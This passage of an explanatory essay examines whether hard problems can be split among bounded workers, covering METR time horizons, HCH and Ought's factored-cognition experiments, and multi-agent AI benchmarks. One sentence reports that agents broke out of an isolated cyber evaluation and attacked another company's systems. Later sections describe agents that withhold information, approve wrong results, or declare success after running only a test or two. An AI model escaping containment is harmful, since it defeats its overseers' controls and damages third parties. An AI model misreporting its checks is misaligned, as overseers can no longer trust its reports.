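Even such a mind would still have two reasons to split a problem. Splitting a weakly coupled problem reduces the number of designs to evaluate, as in the example with twenty yes-or-no choices, and the saving is the same however clever the designer is. Splitting also saves time, because several copies of a system can work on different parts at once. But neither reason requires the separate workers with limited jobs that Drexler's proposal depends on, because a single system could split the design in its own reasoning, and copies working in parallel could all have the same information and goals.

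### How large a task can one system do?

The argument from human limits matters more as AI systems become able to do larger tasks alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this growth in software work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long its tasks take skilled people, mostly by paying some of them to try. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the system runs, and systems that succeed are usually several times faster than people.

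METR counts work as a single task only if it "can't be trivially split into independent pieces", so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex program in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR's time horizon therefore measures how much tightly coupled work one system can do, and such work is the hardest to divide.

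METR (2026) published these estimates in January, before a correction in March that affected some of them:

| System | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

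The horizon doubled every 131 days in the data since 2023 and every 89 days in data since 2024. The estimates are least certain for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and doesn't take the exact figure literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

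A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 7.4 doublings from 12 hours. If the trend continues, it would reach a working year between spring 2027 and spring 2029, depending on the doubling time and which end of Cotra's interval one uses. Even then, METR's comparison is with a newcomer who has little background on the project, and one newcomer's year is a tiny fraction of the work that went into Apollo.

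The trend is also harder to interpret than the doublings suggest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that length barely affects difficulty for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

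Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the systems did worse where they had to use judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. But newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while systems from a year earlier were clearly below it.

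Results from inside AI companies are also lower than METR's tests suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with OpenAI's figure adjusted upward to account for flawed assignments. The task lengths projected from METR's tests at the same success rate are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

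One likely reason is that METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that real tasks often depend on other tasks, and that sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's statement that none of its original tasks involved interacting with other autonomous agents. A system integrator spends much of the day on these things. The measurements show that the self-contained software tasks one AI system can complete are rapidly getting larger. They give much weaker evidence that it could soon do without the other people on a large project, or decide what their jobs should be.

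### What AI systems have that employees lack

AI systems also have some advantages over people as members of a divided organization. An employer who wants a second good crystallographer has to find or train one, but a company can start another copy of an AI system in moments. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on OpenAI's figures, reports that by mid-October over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

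Running the copies costs money. OpenAI puts the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile at $23,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR compared what people and agents spend to speed up the training of a small language model by the same amount. Agents tended to be more cost-effective on small budgets and people on larger ones, with the crossover between zero and $3,300 depending on the agent. That pattern favours giving agents small pieces of a problem, at least for the models in the test.

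Copies may also be easier to coordinate. Some of Becker and Murphy's coordination costs come from conflicts of interest, and copies of one program have no salaries to bargain over. However, Wei Dai and John Wentworth, who both write about AI safety, have debated how much shared interests matter. In the invented example, halving the coordination cost raises the best team size from 25 to 100. Easier coordination therefore favours dividing the work more, although wide knowledge favours dividing it less. But copies share their blind spots, so a second copy of a model is a much weaker check than the second detector was at CERN.

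AI systems have a clearer advantage in record-keeping. An operator can store everything an AI service received, wrote and did, then have another program search it for unresolved questions like those in the Orbiter navigators' emails. But a complete record doesn't show which entries matter, and an AI system's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted.

Designers can also limit an AI system's scope in ways that no employer can limit an employee's. An engineer takes knowledge home, talks to friends and hopes for promotion, whereas a company can run a program without internet access, give it a fixed amount of computing time, and delete its working memory when it delivers its result. These limits work only if the company enforces them. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber evaluation that was supposed to isolate them and attacked another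 company's systems. OpenAI says that its safety work grew faster afterward.

### What the analogy can prove

Nobody has ever run a large organization whose workers were all incapable of looking beyond their jobs. The human record is therefore evidence that people can build an aircraft by dividing the work into bounded jobs, but not that workers who could understand only their own jobs would succeed. The closest case is perhaps the punched-card computing at Los Alamos, which required no wider understanding until an error appeared and the soldiers running the machines had to work out how far it had spread.

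This gap doesn't show that an AI system has to be an open-ended planner. Most of what workers added in these cases was modest: a question about a sensor, a story about a similar copier, a better order for some additions. An AI service could be required to report anything odd and still have a budget, a deadline and no authority to act on its own reports. Somebody else would then have to deal with the reports, and the history of the Orbiter suggests that this is where the arrangement would have trouble.

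The argument from human limits is also weaker than it may seem. A single mind that understood the whole aircraft might design a better one, or design it sooner. But people who want new medicines without a dangerous planner need only a method that works, not the best one, unless competitors who use undivided systems outpace them. The human record shows that division can work well enough even with slow, forgetful workers who have to explain everything to each other in words.

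The comparison is least useful for problems that people haven't solved. Historians can study how NASA divided the journey to the Moon, but they can't tell whether the search for a cure for ageing would divide in a similar way, or whether it would stall until one mind could understand most of biology. They also can't measure how much of Apollo's success came from engineers who thought beyond their assignments, because there was no second programme with engineers who didn't. An experimenter can get closer to an answer by using smaller problems and controlling what each worker sees.

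## Can people solve a hard problem when each sees only a fragment?

Between 2018 and 2020, the research organization Ought ran experiments with human volunteers to test factored cognition, which means solving a thinking task by dividing it into small pieces for workers who do not see the whole. This is stricter than ordinary division of labour. Everyone at Grumman knew that the company was building a lunar lander, but in factored cognition a piece of a physics problem should make sense to someone who doesn't know that the problem is about physics.

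### A tree of questions

Suppose a driver wants to know whether a loaded lorry may cross a bridge. Five people can work this out together. Each receives one question and either answers it directly or splits it into smaller questions for others and combines their answers.

- May the loaded lorry cross the bridge? (Yes, because 14 tonnes is less than 15.)
  - How much does the loaded lorry weigh? (8 + 6 = 14 tonnes.)
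    - How much does the lorry weigh when empty? (8 tonnes, according to its papers.)
    - How much do 240 sacks of 25 kilograms weigh? (6,000 kilograms, or 6 tonnes.)
  - What is the weight limit on the bridge? (15 tonnes, according to the sign.)

The person multiplying 240 by 25 doesn't need to know that the sacks are on a lorry. But if the bridge also has a limit on the weight per axle, all five people can do their parts correctly and still give the driver the wrong answer, because the person at the top didn't think to ask about axles.

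Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an idealized version of such a tree in 2016. He called it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person named Hugh receives a question and can ask a machine subquestions. The machine answers each one exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies. Hugh has to make the questions smaller as he passes them down, or nobody would ever answer one. Messages travel only up and down the tree, so copies in different branches might prove the same mathematical result thousands of times without knowing it.

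Someone asked Christiano what a ten-level tree of people could do if each person had one day and ten subquestions. He guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to something like general relativity, provided that people could also refer each other to texts they hadn't read in full. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains 1,111,111,111 people, who would do about three million years of work in total.

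Christiano was looking for a way to train AI systems. Developers can collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few of what a person does in ten years. They could train a system to imitate the short pieces of work, arrange copies of that system in a tree, train a second system to imitate the tree's answers, and repeat. If trees of short tasks can't solve hard problems, developers will have a strong reason to train their systems another way.

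### What a perfect tree could do

In theory, such a tree can solve very hard problems. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves that if the person can solve any polynomial-time problem, a deep enough HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The proof has Hugh and his copies act out a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, following a fixed table of rules. Hugh writes down the machine's starting position and asks a copy what answer the machine will give. That copy carries out one step, changing at most one symbol and moving the machine at most one square along the tape, then asks another copy the same question about the new position. Eventually a copy finds that the machine has stopped and passes its answer back up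 the chain.

A follow-up from July 2020, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, shows that the tree is not limited to PSPACE and can solve anything a computer could solve in exponential time. In this version, nobody has to copy the tape, because a Hugh can find out what one square holds after step 1,000 by asking about the machine at step 999. If people can also pass on pointers to texts too long for any of them to read, the tree can solve every problem that a computer could settle in finite time.

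We can't infer much about real people from these proofs. A tape with 300 squares, each holding a 0 or a 1, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, so the first proof might require more people than there are atoms in the observable universe. It also assumes that nobody makes a mistake. If each person copied the tape correctly 99.9% of the time, a chain of a thousand people would have a 37% chance of making no errors. A commenter on the original post also objects to how a person is modeled. People can solve small cases of problems that are very hard in general, but nobody can multiply a trillion numbers by hand, which is manageable under the model.

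The people in the proof also don't need any idea of what the machine is calculating, which could be the design of a bridge or a bomb.

### Ten minutes each

Ought's Relay experiment, which Ben Goldhaber ran from September to November 2018, was much more modest. Volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and a computer program. One of the simpler puzzles is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are six ways for 5, from 4 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, but 190,569,291 for 100, so players need a way to count them without listing them all.

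Each player had ten minutes to work in a shared document and a code editor before the next player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over. This continued until somebody's program produced the right answer. Players could read the whole puzzle and all the notes, so Relay did not force anyone to work on a self-contained piece. Goldhaber wanted to see whether players would create such pieces themselves under time pressure.

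The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, players built quickly on each other's work and got the answer. On another, they made 13 attempts and ended with an answer that was wrong by about one part in a hundred million. The longest chain had 41 players, who made good progress on a puzzle about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9, but one line of their program recorded the first digit of a number wrongly. None of the later players found this bug in their ten minutes, and it is probably one reason the chain failed.

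One player later wrote that some documents had grown to ten pages, which took the whole ten minutes to read. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step. For example, one player had worked out that a puzzle needed a fast test of whether a number is prime. The next player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

If each player spends five of their ten minutes catching up by reading, a relay needs twice as many total minutes as one person working alone. If catching up takes nine minutes, the relay needs ten times as many. If it takes all ten, adding players doesn't help. A self-contained subtask like the prime test avoids this problem, but someone first has to spend part of a turn defining it.

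Goldhaber and his co-author, Owain Evans, concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than individuals on such puzzles. They had made no rigorous comparison, and players might have divided the work better with practice. Ought gave further reasons for caution in an earlier report on the experiment. Some volunteers couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, and players who didn't know each other had trouble judging whether they could trust the code they inherited.

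The players also had very little time. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle, and 48 hours spread over 40 puzzles is an average of 72 minutes each. Many of the relays would therefore have failed even if handing over the work had added only a little time. Ought reports that 15 of the 40 puzzles had fewer than five attempts. The low success rate, four out of 40, mostly shows that relays have some overhead, and we can't determine how much from this experiment.

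### Reading a passage in pieces

Ought's other tool, Mosaic, did enforce a tree. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In most sessions, each person had 90 seconds to work on a question and could split it into subquestions for others. Many participants worked at AI organizations, so they had probably thought about the idea before.

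Ought found that a question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours of work, or between 6 and 24 times as much. The groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought concluded that factored cognition was neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and believed that the participants could learn to answer these questions reliably with more time and practice. It also suspected that reading-comprehension questions had not yet tested the hardest part of the problem.

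The 90-second limit caused some of the difficulty. Participants found it frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. Ought had also expected human managers to assign work during the sessions, but this proved harder than expected, so a programmer wrote software to do it. Ought hoped eventually to use the tree itself to decide such things as which piece of work a particular user should see next, which would make the system integrator's job one more set of bounded subtasks. The participants had not got that far and were still debating whether someone who couldn't use all the time assigned to a question should return the rest.

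### Judging an argument one step at a time

Checking an argument may be easier to divide than inventing one. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people could tell true claims from false ones when each person saw only one step of the argument.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, using short quotations to support smaller claims and the smaller claims to support the main one. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. The judges had not read the review. One might see a smaller claim with its quotations, while another saw the main claim with the smaller claims that supported it. Each judge estimated how likely the claim they saw was to be true given that evidence, and the main claim passed only if every step in the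 argument seemed sound.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step each of a two-level tree | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Someone who called every claim false would have been right 51% of the time, so the judges learned something from the fragments. But Ought chose the rule for combining their estimates after seeing the data, and did so separately for each row. For the two-level trees, the best rule accepted a step only if nearly all of its judges gave it at least a 23% chance. Under two other rules, the same judgments were right 59% and 55% of the time. Ought also could not show that two levels worked better than one, although the approach depends on deeper trees handling harder questions.

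The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", and a judge who read only these could easily picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults. Several details in the review made this clear (one of the activists was a college graduate), but they were scattered, and the second expert could quote only 200 characters at a time. In another review, a paragraph about a woman's terrible week left readers with a good opinion of the film, though no sentence in the paragraph praised it.

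In both cases, the evidence was spread across the passage. This is coupling again, because a quotation's meaning depends on sentences the judge can't see. Ought thought that larger trees and written explanations would help, because an expert could then state in one line that the activists were adults and support that claim separately. That might well work for the activists, because someone who has read the whole review already knows what to point out, but it would be much harder if nobody could read the whole text.

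### The calculus challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a harder version of this problem to Christiano in March 2018, before the Relay experiment began. He asked whether a large group of workers could invent Hessian-free optimization if each lived for only one day. The workers would start out knowing only arithmetic, but would be clever enough to understand algebra by the evening.

This is a method for training neural networks. Training means adjusting the network's weights, which are the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. The slope of the error shows which way to adjust each weight. The Hessian is a table that shows how each of these slopes changes as each weight changes, and it can help a program choose much better steps. But a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods avoid writing out the table. To find the effect of moving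 in a direction *v*, a program can compare the slopes at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ (slopes at w + εv − slopes at w) / ε

*w* stands for the current weights, *H* for the Hessian and ε for a very small number. Anyone who knows arithmetic could carry out this calculation from written instructions, but to invent it, someone has to know what a slope is, see why changes in slopes matter, and notice that the program needs only the product *Hv*, not the whole table *H*.

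Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because he could think of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for an engineer to use, as acceleration does for second derivatives. He accepted that the workers could produce the method if they blindly ran a program that was itself intelligent. But the program would then be doing the thinking, and the workers wouldn't understand what it was doing, so their good intentions would have no effect on it. He doubted that people of slightly below average intelligence, living for one day each, would even invent the wheel.

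The proofs about HCH illustrate his point, since everyone in them runs a program without understanding it. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, did something similar in practice when he built a question-answering system that could reuse people's earlier answers. He used it to evaluate two short expressions in a minimal programming language. According to Ought, the answers he gave along the way let the system evaluate every later expression automatically. A tree of simple questions can evidently run any program, but only after someone has written it.

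Christiano replied that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment. He expected to manage tasks that looked even harder to him than Hessian-free optimization, which he didn't propose to use because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. First, he wanted Yudkowsky to say more precisely what he thought would fail. Christiano believed people would eventually converge on good enough answers even if each had little time, and he described their disagreement as being about how far thinking can be divided. He hoped they could find simple, concrete tasks on which they expected different results, then test them.

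Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano explained how the workers would do it. The day limit works like Relay's ten minutes. If learning the necessary mathematics takes months, a worker who starts with arithmetic will never catch up. A tree would need some way around this. Perhaps one worker could use the statement "this quantity tells you how the slope changes" without learning why it is true, much as Low's engineers used a wire without studying the machinery at the other end. Many people use calculus this way, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could invent a new method like that, and Christiano gave no example of it.

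### Do problems divide in general?

John Wentworth argued in 2022 that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people already knows that people are bad at dividing up thinking. He called his post an uncharitable rant and said his considered views were kinder, but the argument is serious. In his view, most staff in a bureaucracy are decent people trying to help, and their organizations still perform badly because too few people can coordinate the work and there are too few good interfaces.

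Wentworth's best examples involve only two people. A business owner who wants a contract knows what the business needs, and a lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would write a better contract than the pair could, and he says he has seen the same with product designers and programmers. Companies would pay a great deal for a general method of combining two people's knowledge without loss, and they have had centuries to find one.

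An engineer who agreed with him described designing complex devices in teams of ten. The members had to explain things to each other constantly, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm, or to realize that the customer needed something slightly different. The engineer thought the same project would collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

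Others pointed out that large companies achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth answered that a hundred people get more done in a month than one person because they work a hundred times as many hours. He was asking whether a group can succeed without any one member doing a large share of the thinking. Assembly lines show that some problems can be divided, but Wentworth argued that Christiano's plan for making AI systems safe would fail if there were a single essential subproblem that people couldn't divide.

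Wei Dai replied that human institutions are a poor guide to HCH. Economists attribute most organizational inefficiency to members' conflicting interests, as when employees exaggerate their contributions or suppliers hide their costs. Under these theories, there would be almost no such waste without conflicting interests, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist. The copies of one person in HCH would share the same goals. Tedious work might not matter much either, because an idealized tree has unlimited labour. Dai was himself sceptical of HCH but thought Wentworth had been too confident about why it would fail.

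Wentworth answered that people with the same goals still lack information. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who seemed to want the same thing but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, but they spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and the negotiations largely stopped. The price helped because nobody could otherwise tell how much a walk or a takeaway meal mattered to somebody else.

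This example shows that people with shared interests still need to communicate, but that a good rule can make communication take much less effort, which supports the other side of the argument. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that developers who build a tree from one AI system have to work out such rules only once, whereas a company has to teach them to every new employee. He also noted that a hundred rounds of training, with two subquestions per worker, would approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use methods that no human bureaucracy could. Wentworth doubted that size would help, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

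He also worried that a worker near the bottom of a huge tree might, without any bad intentions, send back a message that is wrong but very persuasive, and that those above would repeat it. If this happened to one worker in a million, Christiano's ten-level tree would produce about a thousand such messages, and the most persuasive would have the best chance of reaching the top.

### What the experiments can settle

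Ought's volunteers had little reason to mislead each other, but they still spent a lot of time reading notes, looking for bugs and clearing up misunderstandings. Conflicting interests therefore can't be the only source of overhead, which supports Wentworth's view. But the volunteers also differed in skill, often didn't know each other and had little practice, none of which would be true of copies of a single well-trained worker. So the experiments can't show how much overhead would remain if Dai's conditions held.

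The film review test gives some support to Wentworth's worry about persuasion. For most of the false claims and subclaims, the judges' average estimate was above 50%, so people who see only a fragment seem inclined to believe it. No experiment addressed Yudkowsky's challenge directly, because none of the tasks required a new idea that took longer than a worker's turn to learn.

Wentworth treated Relay as a clear failure. A participant had told him that one person would usually ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans, by contrast, say that players in Prize Strings built on what others had done. Before the first game, Shah predicted that a hard puzzle might take a relay more than 50 times as long as one person. He later said he would have been significantly more optimistic if players had been given 30 minutes.

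That difference matters for Drexler's AI services because a bounded subtask doesn't have to be tiny. The engineer cooling a turbine blade may have six months and a shelf of textbooks. A problem that can't be divided into ten-minute pieces might divide well into six-month ones. The engineer who disliked the idea of a hundred part-time colleagues had no complaint about a team of ten. Factored cognition is an extreme form of decomposition, so its failure would set back Christiano's plan much more than Drexler's.

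Mosaic's overhead was about tenfold, and Christiano wrote that a slowdown of that size compared with rival projects would almost certainly doom an approach to AI safety. But an overhead that large wouldn't necessarily be fatal, because he intended to train a system to predict a tree's answers without running the whole tree each time. Developers would incur the overhead mainly during training.

Ought said a better test would need more participants, deeper trees, claims chosen by someone who wasn't also building the arguments, and rules fixed before anyone saw the data. No larger experiment with people seems to have followed. By 2022, according to Wentworth, Ought was working on better interfaces and adding machine learning. Later researchers have mostly used language models as the workers.

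A fairer version of Relay would not have required much labor, though it would have needed more than the 48 hours the volunteers had. If the average puzzle takes one person 55 minutes and a relay is ten times slower, 40 puzzles would need about 370 hours, or roughly nine weeks of one person's working time.

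## How well do AI systems work when a task is divided among them?

It is hard to get nine weeks of work from volunteers, but a company can get it quickly from language models by running many copies at once. Researchers have therefore been able to compare one AI system with a group of them on the same tasks and with the same total effort, a comparison that was missing from Relay.

### One agent or several

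Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organizing agents, which are AI systems that work in steps and use tools such as web search:

- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work in parallel without contact, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralized agents work for an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results.
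- Decentralized agents discuss the task with each other in rounds.
- Hybrid groups have an orchestrator, and the workers can also contact each other.

The researchers decided which agents could communicate. In the centralized groups, the orchestrator decided how to split each task.

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The results differ between versions of the paper. The figures here come from the newest version, which covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. An earlier version covered 180 combinations and four benchmarks, and Kim and Liu (2026) summarized it for Google in a post with the same title.

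| Tasks | Success of a single agent | Success with an orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | Almost none |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | −1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | −19% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50% |

All four kinds of agent group beat the single agent in financial analysis, but none did in Minecraft, where independent agents succeeded only 17% of the time. Averaged over all the results, the groups did 0.3% worse than single agents.

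Records of the runs show why the results differ so much. In one financial task, the orchestrator assigned news and regulation to one agent, company filings to another and the effect on operations to a third. Each agent could do its part without the others, and together they covered more than a single agent that searched one source after another.

In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe took no time, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do.

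The extra agents also used up a limited budget. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement about the same number of tokens (words or parts of words), on average 4,800 per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns and a group with an orchestrator about 28, which left roughly 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the group. The Minecraft result therefore shows that division was wasteful, but not that the group would have failed with a larger budget, which a company with a valuable problem might be willing to pay for.

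Groups also tended to help less on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. There were exceptions. On the office tasks, for example, agents that discussed their work did slightly better than single agents. Kim and Liu nevertheless expect better models to increase the need for groups. The 45% threshold suggests that better models will reduce that need on any fixed set of tasks, though people will also attempt harder tasks with them. The strongest models in the comparison date from 2025, and newer ones can do much longer tasks alone.

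### Does an orchestrator catch mistakes?

In the best-known figures from this research, independent agents "amplified" errors by a factor of 17.2 and groups with an orchestrator by 4.4. According to the newest version of the paper, this factor measures extra work caused by coordination failures, as estimated from the text of the runs. Kim and Liu describe it as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, which makes it sound as if independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. But independent agents succeeded on 37% of tasks overall, compared with 46% for groups with an orchestrator and 47% for single agents.

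More specific measurements do support the idea that an orchestrator catches mistakes. Independent agents overlooked something already established in 24% of cases, compared with 8% for centralized groups. Centralized groups also contradicted themselves less often. When the workers could also contact each other, coordination failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments rose from 1.8% to 12.4%.

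An orchestrator does not have to be the most capable member of its group. Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models on the web research tasks, and strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one for all three companies' models. This result comes from only one benchmark, and dividing a search for information may be much easier than dividing the design of an engine.

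Larger groups of agents eventually have the trouble that Brooks described. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built web applications together, the number of tokens used per agent fell as the group grew to about eight agents, then rose. Token counts don't measure quality, so a group that uses more tokens per agent could still produce a better application.

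Cemri and colleagues studied the failures themselves in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). In the first version, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), experts examined five frameworks for running groups of agents on 150 tasks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the size of the later collection as 1,642 records from seven frameworks, with labels from a language model. Cemri and colleagues sorted what went wrong into 14 types and three groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies their scheme to other agents, gives examples:

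| Where the failure lies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Design of the system | An agent disobeys the instructions for its task |
| Work between agents | An agent goes ahead without asking about something unclear, withholds information, or ignores what another agent tells it |
| Checking | An agent stops before the task is finished, or approves a wrong result |

The engineers who dropped the Mars Climate Orbiter's daily turn without telling the navigators would fit in the second row. Cemri and colleagues also compare AI systems with human organizations. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them as saying that better models will not be enough to remove all these failures, because even capable individuals can fail badly in a flawed organization. Their evidence on how to fix the failures is weaker than their account of the causes. They tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but found that these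 alone were not enough either. Some of the failures also have little to do with dividing the task, since a single agent can ignore its instructions or stop too early.

### Where companies advise splitting

*Building multi-agent systems*, Anthropic's advice on when to use several agents, estimates that groups of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. It also reports that some teams spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that better instructions for a single agent worked just as well. These are the company's own observations, and it has not published data to support them. But Anthropic charges for its Claude models by the token, so it has little to gain from persuading customers to use fewer.

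In one of its experiments, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer worked on software together, and they spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. This is like Parnas's first division of the index program, which followed the order of processing and made every programmer depend on the same details. Anthropic recommends that the agent that writes a feature should also test it, because it already knows why it made each choice. It suggests splitting work only where the pieces need different information:

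- Research on Asian and European markets can go ahead separately.
- The visible part of a website and the part that runs on a server can have different agents, if these agree on how the two parts communicate.
- A separate agent can run a set of tests without knowing how the software works inside.

Agents whose only job is to check work tend to run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success, so Anthropic advises developers to tell them explicitly to run every test.

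### A million steps without a mistake

None of these comparisons involved a task as long as building an aircraft. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a very long task, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

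Each agent made a single move. It received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and returned its move and the new positions, from which the next agent started. This resembles the proof about HCH in which each copy of Hugh carries out one step of a Turing machine, except that the agents could make mistakes.

A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Meyerson and colleagues therefore had several agents answer independently at each step, and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of accepting the right one is

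1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With *p* at 0.999 and a lead of two votes, the group accepts a wrong move about once in a million steps, so it has a 35% chance of finishing without an error. With a lead of three, the chance is 99.9%.

This calculation assumes that the agents' mistakes are unrelated, but copies of a model can make the same mistakes. In the experiment, very long or badly formatted answers were more likely to be wrong, and discarding them reduced the number of steps on which two agents both made a mistake. One step still took 18 rounds of voting, but GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, completed the whole puzzle without an error.

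The researchers chose how to divide the task and supplied the strategy. They say that their experiment tests whether agents can carry out a plan, and that discovering good divisions automatically is a separate question. They also acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the puzzle.

Their success does show that a strictly sequential task can still divide well. An agent making move 500,000 needs to know where the disks are, but not how they got there, so the handover fits in a few lines, whereas Relay's players had to read up to ten pages. The Minecraft groups also had little to hand over, but a single agent could easily finish their tasks, so coordinating added work and gained them almost nothing.

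The pieces probably didn't need to be this small. The researchers' formula for the cost of the whole task contains the factor 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where *m* is the number of moves each agent makes. With *p* at 0.999, giving each agent ten moves would raise the cost by only about 1%. Giving each a thousand moves would make the cost 2.7 times as high, and ten thousand would make it about 22,000 times as high. The formula assumes a constant error rate per move, though in practice the rate might rise as answers get longer. But it suggests that an agent's task has to be short compared with the average number of moves between its mistakes, which becomes easier to achieve as models improve.

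### When the tests ran out

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns code people can read into instructions a computer can run. In early 2026, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000.

There was no orchestrator. Carlini told each agent to break the problem into small pieces and keep going. An agent claimed a piece by putting a file named after it in a shared folder, and most agents picked the most obvious unclaimed piece. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because the agents would otherwise have solved the wrong problem.

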